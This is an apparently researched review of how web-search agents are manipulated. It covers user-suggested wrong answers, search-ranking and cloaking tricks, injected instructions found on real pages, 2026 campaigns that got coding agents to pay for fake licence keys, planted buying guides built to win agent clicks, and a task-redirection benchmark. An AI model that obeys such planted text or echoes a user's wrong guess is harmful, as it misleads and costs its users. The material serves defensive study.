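Users often have a guess when they ask a question. In the third experiment, one possible question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents based on records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, which is the right answer, and three based on later records name Maren Corvane. In some trials, the user adds that they believe the answer is Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent can make up to eight tool calls. Counter-evidence here means documents that support the right answer and so contradict the user's guess.

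| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in surfacing counter-evidence | Drop in opening it | Followed the user after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% of 66 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% of 51 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% of 135 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% of 146 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% of 148 |

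The first three numeric columns are in percentage points. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy, but Fable 5 again had too many missing responses to tell whether it did.

When given a suggested answer, the two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna surfaced it in 76 per cent of trials without a suggestion and 20.5 per cent with one. Its queries probably explain the drop. The suggested name appeared in 14 per cent of them without the suggestion and 79 per cent with it, and a keyword search for Corvane returns documents about Corvane. Luna may have been looking for support or just copying the user's words, and the experiment can't show which. A search engine that matches meanings might be less sensitive to the name.

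Counter-evidence usually appeared in Qwen3-Next's results, but the model did not open it. GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 found and opened it nearly as often as before, but still became less accurate. When the user suggested the wrong answer, GLM-5 gave that answer in 25 per cent of the trials in which it opened counter-evidence, up from 1 per cent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that models agree with the truth less often when a health question presupposes a wrong answer, even if the software supplies the documents.

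Both ways of failing also appeared in a collection of about 100,000 documents. Pagadala and colleagues gave agents one of their own earlier wrong guesses as a tentative answer. This raised the share of runs that ended in that guess from 2 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 per cent for Nemotron. The page with the right answer surfaced in eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended in the guess, but the agent opened it in only three. It never surfaced in the 21 Nemotron runs. Accuracy fell from 29 to 26 per cent for Qwen3.5 and rose from 13 to 19 per cent for Nemotron. The questions were hard, so the guess often replaced another wrong answer rather than a right one.

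Taking a user's guess seriously can be sensible. When the user in Xiao and Yu's experiment suggested the right answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most, and it had also lost the most from wrong suggestions. Asking agents to state their own guess before searching had smaller and less consistent effects. But agents do search from their own guesses. In *LiveBrowseComp (2026)*, the key information in more than half of every model's queries came from the model's own reasoning instead of from search results, and the share rose as the search went on.

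An attacker may influence what the user asks by influencing what the user believes. If an advertisement has told the hiker that a certain filter weighs 60 grams, the hiker may ask the agent to confirm it. If the agent repeats the claim in its query, the search will favour pages that repeat it too, including the advertiser's. An attacker can also write a page to match a mistaken belief that many people already hold, and wait for them to ask their agents about it.

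### Telling the agent to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions as remedies, each on six models, with the wrong suggestion still in place. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no instruction.

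| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opening | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

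When models that had failed to find or open the counter-evidence were told to seek contrary evidence, they opened it more often and answered more accurately. Telling Qwen3-Next to read both sides hardly helped, perhaps because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen. GLM-5 was already opening the right documents, and the instruction seems to have changed how it weighed them.

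MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence when told to seek it, and its accuracy fell. One possible reason is that the instruction applies to right hypotheses as well as wrong ones. An agent that correctly leans towards Vantiel also has to look for evidence against her, and it can find the documents naming Corvane. On the open web, an agent that follows either instruction will look for pages that dispute a correct answer, and an attacker's page may be the only one.

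## How has web search been manipulated, for people and now for machines?

Long before search agents existed, researchers studied how the order of search results affects people, and publishers competed for the top places. More recently, instructions to AI models have begun to appear on web pages.

### What people click when the order changes

Joachims and colleagues (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005) and Pan and colleagues (*In Google We Trust*, 2007) tracked students' eye movements as they searched with Google. Some students saw the results in Google's order, some with the first two swapped, and some with the top ten reversed. Judges rated the results for relevance, so the researchers could tell when a student chose a worse result because it was higher up.

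The students often favoured links near the top, even when the snippets there were less relevant. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order, students looked at the list more carefully but still had less success than those who saw the normal order. The researchers concluded that clicks are informative but biased, because they partly reflect trust in the ranking. That trust is reasonable as long as the ranking is usually good. The samples were small, though, and students may not search the way other people do.

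### Moving opinions by reordering the same pages

Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results also changes what people believe. *The search engine manipulation effect* reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted these voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with 1,137 US residents and three topics unrelated to elections: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic. Participants read a short summary of each side, gave their opinions, searched for up to 15 minutes and then gave their opinions again.

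Participants used a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. Reviewers had rated how far each page leaned to one side. A third of the participants saw the pages in order from one extreme to the other, a third saw the reverse order, and a control group saw pages from the two sides alternate. Everyone could open any of the 30 pages, so the groups differed only in the order.

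The main measure was

manipulation power = (number on the favoured side after − number before) / (number before)

In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups started on the side that their ranking favoured, and 155 ended there. The manipulation power is the net gain of 31 people divided by the 124 who started on that side, or 25 per cent. The share of the combined groups on the favoured side rose by only 13 percentage points, from 50 to 63 per cent. Because the measure depends on the starting number, the same gain would have counted as 100 per cent if only 31 people had started on the favoured side.

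| Topic | On the favoured side before | After | Manipulation power | Change as a share of the group | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 points | 38% |
| Fracking | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 points | 50% |
| Sexual orientation | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 points | 29% |

The order of search results shifted people's opinions of fracking in both directions. On an 11-point scale, people who saw favourable pages first moved 0.70 points towards fracking, and those who saw critical pages first moved 1.76 points against it. The control group, who saw alternating results, moved 0.73 points against it just from reading about the topic. Compared with that group, putting favourable pages first moved people 1.43 points towards fracking, and putting critical pages first moved them 1.03 points against it.

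The design probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. The participants had no strong views, could not consult other sources and answered again as soon as they had finished. The rankings were also extremely one-sided. Up to half of the participants noticed the bias, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Epstein and Li accept that the effect could fade and that their participants, recruited through an online work platform in 2016, may not represent the public. But they argue that a real search engine could expose people to the same bias many times.

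Much of the evidence also comes from one research group. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, and Epstein is the first author of eight. One of the other seven is *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), in which Draws and colleagues studied people with mild opinions on five debated topics. The search results were balanced overall, and only their order favoured one side. Opinions changed by about the same amount however biased the order was. An exploratory analysis suggested that people had moved towards the majority view among the results they examined.

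In another independent study, Pogacar and colleagues (2017) slanted search results about ten medical treatments towards correct or incorrect claims. People who saw results slanted towards incorrect claims made more wrong decisions than they did without any search results.

These findings are consistent if the order of results changes opinions mainly by changing what people read. Someone who reads only the first screen of results in Epstein and Li's mock engine sees one side. The order may have little effect on people who read pages from both sides. Opening a page would then be the important step in the chain of exposure for people as well as for agents.

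### Gaming the ranking, and cloaking

The researchers controlled the order of the results in these experiments, but publishers have to influence a real search engine from outside. When search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, publishers repeated popular search terms, sometimes in text that visitors couldn't see. When Google began to treat links as a sign of quality, publishers built networks of sites that linked to one another. Search engines penalise such tricks, and publishers look for new ones. Epstein and Li cite an estimate that moving up one place can increase clicks by 32.3 per cent.

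Cloaking means sending different versions of a page to different visitors. A site can send a page full of relevant text to a search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages for the index) and send people an advertisement. It can also send a security scanner a harmless page and send real visitors a scam.

Agents give a dishonest site a third kind of visitor to write for. In *AI Agent Traps* (March 2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues described servers that look for signs of an agent, such as traces of automation software, and send it a page that looks the same as the normal one but contains hidden instructions. They add that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would make this easier. Users would also find the deception hard to discover, because anyone who opened the page to check it would get the harmless version.

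### Instructions already on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how many web pages already contain instructions aimed at AI models. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about the attack. After checking the matches, they were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

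The researchers also used two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. They searched those services specifically for injected instructions, so the larger total helps describe the instructions but not estimate how common they are.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
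| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the people who wrote the instructions seem to have wanted to annoy, detect or keep out AI systems. In the Common Crawl data, 81 per cent of the instructions came from the site's operator and 2 per cent from visitors' comments.

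The instructions most relevant to steering are the 1,521 that promote something, about a tenth of the total. Fewer people than that are trying it, because the count includes 542 instructions to cite a particular source, nearly all from one site that had put the same text on 540 pages. Across all aims, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues found about 70 per cent of the instructions in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Including text hidden by its styling, the figure was 87 per cent. In data from the security company Palo Alto Networks, however, 37.8 per cent of instructions were in visible text. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Palo Alto Networks counts a line in a page's footer as visible, while Khodayari and colleagues count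 low-contrast text and text outside the visible part of the window as hidden.

Many instructions had been there for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained one. But this figure covers only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it misses any instructions that had disappeared by then. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, 34 per cent of the instructions they had found in the main page content were gone.

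To test the instructions, the researchers chose 100 and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the instructions in 3.9 per cent of trials when given the page as plain text, 1.1 per cent when given its code and 0.2 per cent when given the server's full response. Small models given plain text followed them most often, in 8 per cent of trials. The rates for the two longer formats are low partly because 20 to 26 per cent of those trials ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. The plain-text rate could also be too low, because converting a page to plain text usually removes headers and comments, and may have removed some of the instructions with them.

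### How often would an agent meet one?

If each search returned ten pages picked at random from the crawl, an agent would meet an injected instruction about once in 12,400 searches. An agent that ran 60 searches on a hard question would meet one in about one question in 200. But search engines don't pick pages at random, so the real exposure is

exposure per search = Σ (share of searches for *q*) × P(an injected page surfaces for *q*), summed over all queries *q*

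For most queries, the second factor is probably lower than it would be in a random draw. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer instructions on the 10,000 most popular sites, and the chatbot logs showed that ten domains can supply a fifth to a third of an agent's results. About half of the instructions were in headers, which many agents probably never receive.

When an attacker targets a particular query, the probability that an agent making that query sees the attacker's page can be close to one. Suppose one search in 100,000 is for a particular piece of software, and an attacker's page always appears in the results. That adds only one exposure per 100,000 searches to the average, but every agent that searches for the software sees the page. Counting pages across the whole web can't show how concentrated the exposure is.

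The count is also a lower limit. Khodayari and colleagues note that they would miss instructions that are unusually worded, in other languages or inside images, as well as pages cloaked for agents. More importantly for search, they counted only instructions, so the total leaves out pages that make false claims, such as the one about the 60-gram filter.

### Six kinds of trap

Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "AI agent trap" to mean any online content designed to misdirect or exploit an agent that visits it. They sort traps by the part of the agent's work that each trap attacks.

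| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in parts of a page that people can't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative or emotional wording that biases a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in documents the agent retrieves |
| Behavioural control | Action | Instructions to send private data to an attacker |
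| Systemic | Groups of agents | A false signal that makes many agents act at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Output designed to get a tired reviewer's approval |

The evidence for these classes is uneven. In one study that Franklin and colleagues cite, instructions added to the code of 280 web pages changed AI summaries of those pages in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In another, injected instructions partly took over agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, but the agents completed the attacker's whole goal much less often. Franklin and colleagues call systemic and human-in-the-loop traps more theoretical.

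According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin put it more strongly in public, writing that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. Both statements can be true, because a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work under some conditions, not that criminals have used it.

None of the paper's six classes is specifically about getting an agent to choose a page. The paper mostly covers what happens once the agent has reached a page or a retriever has supplied the text. An attacker on the open web must first get the page chosen, and some have tried to do so with ordinary ranking tricks.

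### Cases from 2026

The clearest examples are two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that combined manipulated search rankings with hidden instructions. The first used a site that posed as documentation for a Python library (a package of reusable code). According to SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, the library was fake and the site used keyword-heavy pages to rank for its name. Few legitimate pages would compete for an invented name, but an agent would have little reason to search for that name unless it had seen it elsewhere.

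The site told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. It also tried to scam human developers. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. SC Media reported that researchers linked the attacker to ten code repositories for similar sites, some of which asked agents for small payments to settle copyright disputes.

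The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a misspelt version of its address. Hidden text told agents to treat the site as authoritative and rank it first. Two of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged it legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. None did when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

In both tests, Zscaler's agent was already on the attacker's site or had its content, so the results measure only adoption. They also don't show whether any user lost money.

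Palo Alto Networks described twelve other live cases in March 2026. One site claimed in its footer to be the only trusted source for a betting service it was impersonating. Others tried to make agents donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000. In December 2025 the company had reported a more elaborate attack, a scam advertisement for military-style glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The company knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in actual use. About 8 per cent of the instructions in its data were meant to get a site recommended, close to the tenth that Khodayari and colleagues classed as promotion.

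The security company Forcepoint found ten more live examples, whose aims included fraud and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

Such attacks may be growing more common. Google searched several versions of Common Crawl and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of what it found was unsophisticated, and many of the people behind it seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. But Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and Google expected attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

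### What carries over from people to agents

Tricks that raise a page's ranking for people carry over most directly to agents. Publishers have been trying to influence search engine indexes for decades. An agent that uses an ordinary search engine gets its results from one of these indexes, so a page that rises in the ranking for people may rise for the agent too.

Findings about how result order affects people apply less directly to agents. People tend to start at the top and stop early, while an agent receives the whole list at once, and models differ widely in how much order affects them. But the results from Draws and colleagues suggest that people's opinions follow the balance of what they read, and the same may be true of agents. In the tests on systematic reviews, result order also changed the balance of evidence that agents opened.

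Hidden instructions are mostly a new problem. Older hidden-text spam used invisible words to influence a page's ranking, and the people who opened the page never read them. An agent may read hidden text, so an attacker can use it to give the agent instructions that a person wouldn't see. People can still fall for a visible demand for money, as the fake documentation site's owner evidently hoped.

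Noticing manipulation may not be enough for people or models to resist it. In one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6 per cent of participants who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. They may have read more of the biased results, so noticing did not necessarily make them more vulnerable. Khodayari and colleagues recorded six trials in which a model identified an injected instruction and followed it anyway.

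Agents are also more alike than people. Two copies of the same model, given the same instructions and search results, will often behave similarly, so an attacker can test a page privately before publishing it. A page that works on a popular model may work on many of its users' agents. Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that groups of agents could respond to a false signal together because they were trained in similar ways.

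Agents can also run many more searches than people. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On result pages without an AI-written summary, people clicked a result on 15 per cent of visits. The agents in the BrowseComp tests opened pages at a similar rate, between 6 and 22 per 100 searches, but they ran dozens of searches for a single question, which gave an attacker many more chances to be read. Those questions were unusually hard, and the gap would be smaller for everyday ones.

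When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits and a source cited in the summary on about 1 per cent. The researchers collected the result pages a few weeks later, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw, and the study can't show that the summaries reduced clicks. But if people check an agent's sources this rarely, few will see the planted page that led to a wrong answer.

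## Can an attacker get an agent to open its page?

Agents open a planted page much more often when its search result looks like the kind of page they want. The main evidence is the product experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which the planted page always appears in the results and the agent decides whether to open it. The experiment is an example of generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI systems show, cite or recommend it. Most GEO researchers rewrite a single page, but Ye and colleagues also changed what the agent sees before it opens the page and where it can go afterwards.

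### One planted result among nine real ones

Each test paired a shopping question with an invented product that suited it. When the agent searched, the software fetched nine real results from Google and put a page about the invented product in fifth place. The agent's instructions were to run two to five searches and open two to five pages before answering.

The planted result led to an ordinary product page in the plain version and to a page presented as a buying guide in the other. The guide's title and address used words typical of reviews and comparisons. It linked to six supporting pages, including a review, a news report and a forum thread, all based on the same product description. The table shows how often agents opened the planted result in the first round of searching.

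| Model | Questions | Plain product page | Buying guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 14.1% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 121 | 43.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 27.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 121 | 37.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 64 | 12.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 121 | 38.8% | 59.5% |

Ye and colleagues give no error bars, and two of the three question sets are small. A simple calculation that treats every run as independent gives an increase for GPT-5.1 of 13 to 43 percentage points on the set of 64 questions, 5 to 30 on the set of 121, and 18 to 26 on the set of 1,000. The size of the effect is uncertain on the small sets, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase that appears in all seven comparisons.

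The agents chose sensibly given what they could see. Someone who asks which water filter to buy usually needs a comparison more than a manufacturer's page. The planted result looked like an independent comparison, but its page was made to promote one product.

The title, address and snippet all changed together, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. The address may have mattered a lot, because in the example that Ye and colleagues publish, it resembles the name of Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation whose reputation could explain some of the gain. *MalURLBench* (2026), a collection of 61,845 disguised addresses of malicious sites, tests the address separately, and its results suggest that disguising an address makes models considerably more likely to accept it.

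### Rewriting the page text

Changing only the text of the plain page didn't help. Ye and colleagues tried three published GEO methods with GPT-5.1, keeping the page's title and address the same.

| Version of the plain page | Opened in first round (64 / 121 / 1,000 questions) | Recommended (64 / 121 / 1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1% / 43.8% / 27.0% | 35.9% / 56.2% / 59.0% |
| C-SEO | 12.5% / 38.0% / 26.8% | 35.9% / 54.5% / 56.0% |
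| E-GEO | 14.1% / 40.5% / 25.8% | 35.9% / 55.4% / 58.8% |
| AutoGEO | 9.4% / 29.8% / 19.8% | 28.1% / 43.8% / 53.7% |

Rewriting a page could have changed its snippet, because the software picked text from the page that matched the agent's query. But a snippet had at most 150 characters, so the agent couldn't see most of the new text until it opened the page. AutoGEO made pages more than four times as long on average, which may have pushed the useful words out of the snippet. AutoGEO also used a much smaller model for the rewriting, so this was not a fair test of the method.

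Rewriting can still help a page appear in search results, but this experiment could not detect that because the planted page always appeared. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), pages from a pool of 50 competed for ten places in the results. Rewriting raised the share of pages that got a place from 51.7 to 67.4 per cent. Among pages that got a place, the share the model cited rose from 85.2 to 89.4 per cent. Most of the overall gain therefore came from getting more pages into the results. However, the pages were ranked with BM25, which relies on keywords, while commercial search engines also use many other signals.

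### Is opening the bottleneck?

The published figures also make it possible to work out how often an agent opened any page about the invented product. Ye and colleagues report the share of runs in which the agent opened one in the first round, and the share in which it first opened one later. No run can count in both, so

ever opened = opened in first round + first opened later

For GPT-5.1 on the 64 questions, this sum was 37.5 per cent (14.1 + 23.4) with the plain page and 68.8 per cent (42.2 + 26.6) with the buying guide. The recommendation rates were 35.9 per cent with the plain page and 67.2 per cent with the buying guide.

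| Model | Questions | Plain page: ever opened | Plain page: recommended | Guide: ever opened | Guide: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 121 | 65.3% | 56.2% | 76.9% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 58.9% | 59.0% | 73.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 42.2% | 40.6% | 64.1% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 121 | 56.2% | 52.9% | 74.4% | 65.3% |
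| Qwen-3.6 | 64 | 25.0% | 39.1% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 121 | 48.8% | 61.2% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

With GPT-5.1, the rate at which the agent opens a page about the product is close to the rate at which it recommends the product, and the two rise together. This is what we would expect if the attacker's main obstacle were getting the agent to open a page. But these rates are totals across runs, so they don't show whether the agent recommended the product in the same runs in which it opened a page about it. The agent might also open a page because the snippet has already inclined it toward the product, rather than opening it first and then being persuaded.

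In a further test that avoids that second problem, Ye and colleagues made GPT-5.1 open the buying guide at the start of every run. It then recommended the product for 89.1 per cent of the 64 questions, compared with 67.2 per cent when it could choose what to open, and for 93.4 per cent of the 121, compared with 71.9 per cent. That is 14 more recommendations on the smaller set and 26 more on the larger. When it had a choice, the agent had opened none of the planted pages in 20 runs on the smaller set and 28 on the larger. In most of those runs, it seems to have failed to recommend the product because it hadn't opened a planted page, although opening the guide earlier may also have made the guide more persuasive.

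Qwen is the exception, since some of its recommendations with the plain page rested on search results alone. If *n* is the share of runs without an opening, the share of those that still ended in a recommendation is at least

(recommended − ever opened) / *n*

On the 64 questions this is (39.1 − 25.0) / 75.0, or 19 per cent, and on the 121 it is 24 per cent. For a model like this, a defence that only discouraged opening the page would not prevent a good part of the attacker's success.

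Getting an agent to open a planted page more often doesn't always lead to more recommendations either. In one variation, the buying guide linked to one supporting page instead of six. On the 121 questions, GPT-5.1 opened a planted page in 86 runs with this guide and 79 with the plain page, but recommended the product in 67 and 68 runs, respectively. Getting the agent to open a page was a large obstacle in these tests, but the attacker also needed persuasive content.

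### Links and supporting pages

Ye and colleagues tested the value of links separately by making GPT-5.1 open the planted page first. They compared the buying guide with a review of the product, each with and without links to the supporting pages.

| First page | Recommended, without links (64 / 121 questions) | Recommended, with links (64 / 121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying guide | 76.6% / 70.2% | 89.1% / 93.4% |
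| Review | 75.0% / 81.8% | 82.8% / 87.6% |

Links raised the recommendation rate in all four comparisons. The agent followed links from the guide in 26 to 30 per cent of runs, but followed links from the review in at most 7 per cent. It also searched for the product by name slightly less often when links were available, so following them may have replaced some of its own checking.

When the models could browse freely, GPT-5.1 followed a link to a supporting page in 9 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the question set, Qwen in 7 to 8 per cent, and Claude in at most 2 per cent. Claude still recommended the product more often with the buying guide than with the plain page, so following links can't explain most of that increase.

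GPT-5.1's recommendation rate also rose with the number of supporting pages. With one, three and six pages, it was 45.3, 50.0 and 67.2 per cent on the 64 questions, and 55.4, 59.5 and 71.9 per cent on the 121. The first-round opening rate showed no such trend on the smaller set, where it was 37.5, 48.4 and 42.2 per cent. This is as expected if the agent chose the guide from its search result without knowing how many pages supported it. Since that result was nearly the same each time, the 11-point swing also gives an idea of how much these small tests can vary by chance.

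Six independently rewritten pages with no links between them helped the product much more with Qwen than with GPT-5.1. Qwen recommended it for 60.9 per cent of the 64 questions, up from 39.1 per cent with the plain page, while GPT-5.1 rose only from 35.9 to 39.1 per cent. Part of the buying guide's advantage with Qwen may therefore come from having several pages rather than one.

GPT-5.1 was more likely to recommend the planted product when it could run more searches and open more pages. On the 64 questions, it recommended the product 51.6 per cent of the time with three searches and three pages, 67.2 per cent with five of each, and 68.8 per cent with seven. With seven, the agent followed links to supporting pages in 34 per cent of runs, up from 2 per cent with three. Much of this extra reading led to pages with the same origin, so it was a weaker check on false claims than reading more normally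 is.

The design contributed to this. The invented product had no presence on the real web, so an agent that searched for it by name got only planted pages. A general follow-up search again put a planted page in fifth place. An agent that tried to check the product could find more promotion but no independent criticism. A new product could be in much the same position, but an established one would have real reviews and complaints. The results for recommendations therefore reflect the combined effect of the guide's cues, content and links and the software's treatment of later searches.

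### When a snippet has to beat its rivals

*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) studied a simpler choice. The system selected the three most relevant of seven to ten shopping results and could not open any pages. A search engine's AI-written summary makes a similar selection when it chooses sources to cite. Smirnov trained a small language model to rewrite one result's snippet, rewarding the model whenever the system selected that result.

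Training failed at first, when the rewriter saw only the snippet it had to improve. Once it could also see the competing snippets, it learned to get its result selected more often. Smirnov concludes that a snippet's appeal depends on the snippets it competes with. This agrees with the choice rule in SNIF-ACT, where improving one link lowers the probability of clicking the others. An attacker could see most of the competing snippets by running the search, although the results may differ by the time an agent sees them.

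Longer snippets also did better, so the rewriter kept adding words until Smirnov penalised length. Real search engines limit snippet length and usually choose the text themselves. Publishers can influence that choice by changing their pages, but they have less control than the rewriter had.

In one test, Smirnov added irrelevant or harmful material to a result's title, and the system did not select the result even though it had an optimised snippet. In another, a competitor's snippet contained harmful material. The rewriter copied some of that material into the snippet it was writing, and the system cited the result with the rewritten snippet. An honest publisher who used such a rewriter could spread an attacker's text by accident. Smirnov tried these attacks on very few cases, so the tests don't show how common these outcomes are.

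The training worked against GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano, but not against GPT-5-mini. When Smirnov shuffled different parts of the results, GPT-5-mini's selections changed most when the addresses moved, while the GPT-4.1 models' selections changed most when the snippets moved. Relying on addresses may protect a model from a polished snippet, but it would also make a lookalike address more useful to an attacker.

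### Diverting an agent in the middle of a task

An agent can also reach an attacker's page from a site it already trusts. Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested this in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), using copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They put persuasive instructions in places outsiders can write to, such as an email or a product review, with a link or button leading to another site. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked.

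The benchmark combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted texts, giving 630 cases for each of six models. Agents clicked in 948 of the 3,780 runs, or 25 per cent. The rate ranged from 13 per cent (±2.6 points) for GPT-5 to 43 per cent (±3.9 points) for DeepSeek-R1. These margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent although many share a task or a text. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17 per cent of cases, but it completed only 22 per cent of the ordinary tasks without an attack, so its low click rate may partly reflect limited ability rather than resistance to the attack. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

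Korgul and colleagues found that the form of the link mattered a great deal. They gave three models the same email task with the same 35 texts, and changed only whether the text came with a button or an ordinary link.

| Model | Clicked a button | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46% | 6% |

Mentioning the user's task also helped the attacker. On a calendar task, replacing general wording with a reference to the event raised the average success rate from 3.3 to 18.6 per cent. A similar change on a food-delivery site raised it from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent. These are only two tasks, but the result makes sense, since an agent looks for things that help it complete the user's task. Location also mattered. On the copy of LinkedIn, three models followed planted text more than ten times as often when it was in the profile's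 "About" section as when it was in an unrelated post. The tasks were about a candidate's background, so the "About" section was a likely place to find the answer.

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Attackers may therefore be able to test their pages on a robust model and then use them against weaker ones.

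In these tests, the agent had already read the planted instructions when it decided to click. The benchmark measures whether an agent follows an instruction to open a page, while the experiment by Ye and colleagues measures whether it chooses a page from search results. A defence that recognises instructions could help with the first problem but would not flag a buying guide's title, which contains no instructions.

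Agents that look at images of web pages also respond to appearance. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, changed how one item looked on five shopping, travel and news pages without changing its text. Bright backgrounds raised the chance of a click by 11.7 percentage points on average across four agents, and agents also clicked larger items more often. Fonts and text colour had no consistent effect. OpenAI's agent clicked the item 36 per cent of the time when it was at the top of the page, but 6 per cent when it was in a sidebar. A seller rarely controls the layout of someone else's site, but may be able to buy a more prominent place on it.

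### Appearing in the results without a guarantee

Ye and colleagues guaranteed their page a place in the results, as Chen and colleagues did when they tested what agents do after reading. They did this because testing a real search engine would have meant publishing false product information. But the test therefore doesn't measure how often a planted page would appear in search results in the first place. If it appeared for one relevant request in a hundred, raising the chance of a first-round opening from 14.1 to 42.2 per cent would raise the number of such openings from about 1.4 to 4.2 per thousand requests.

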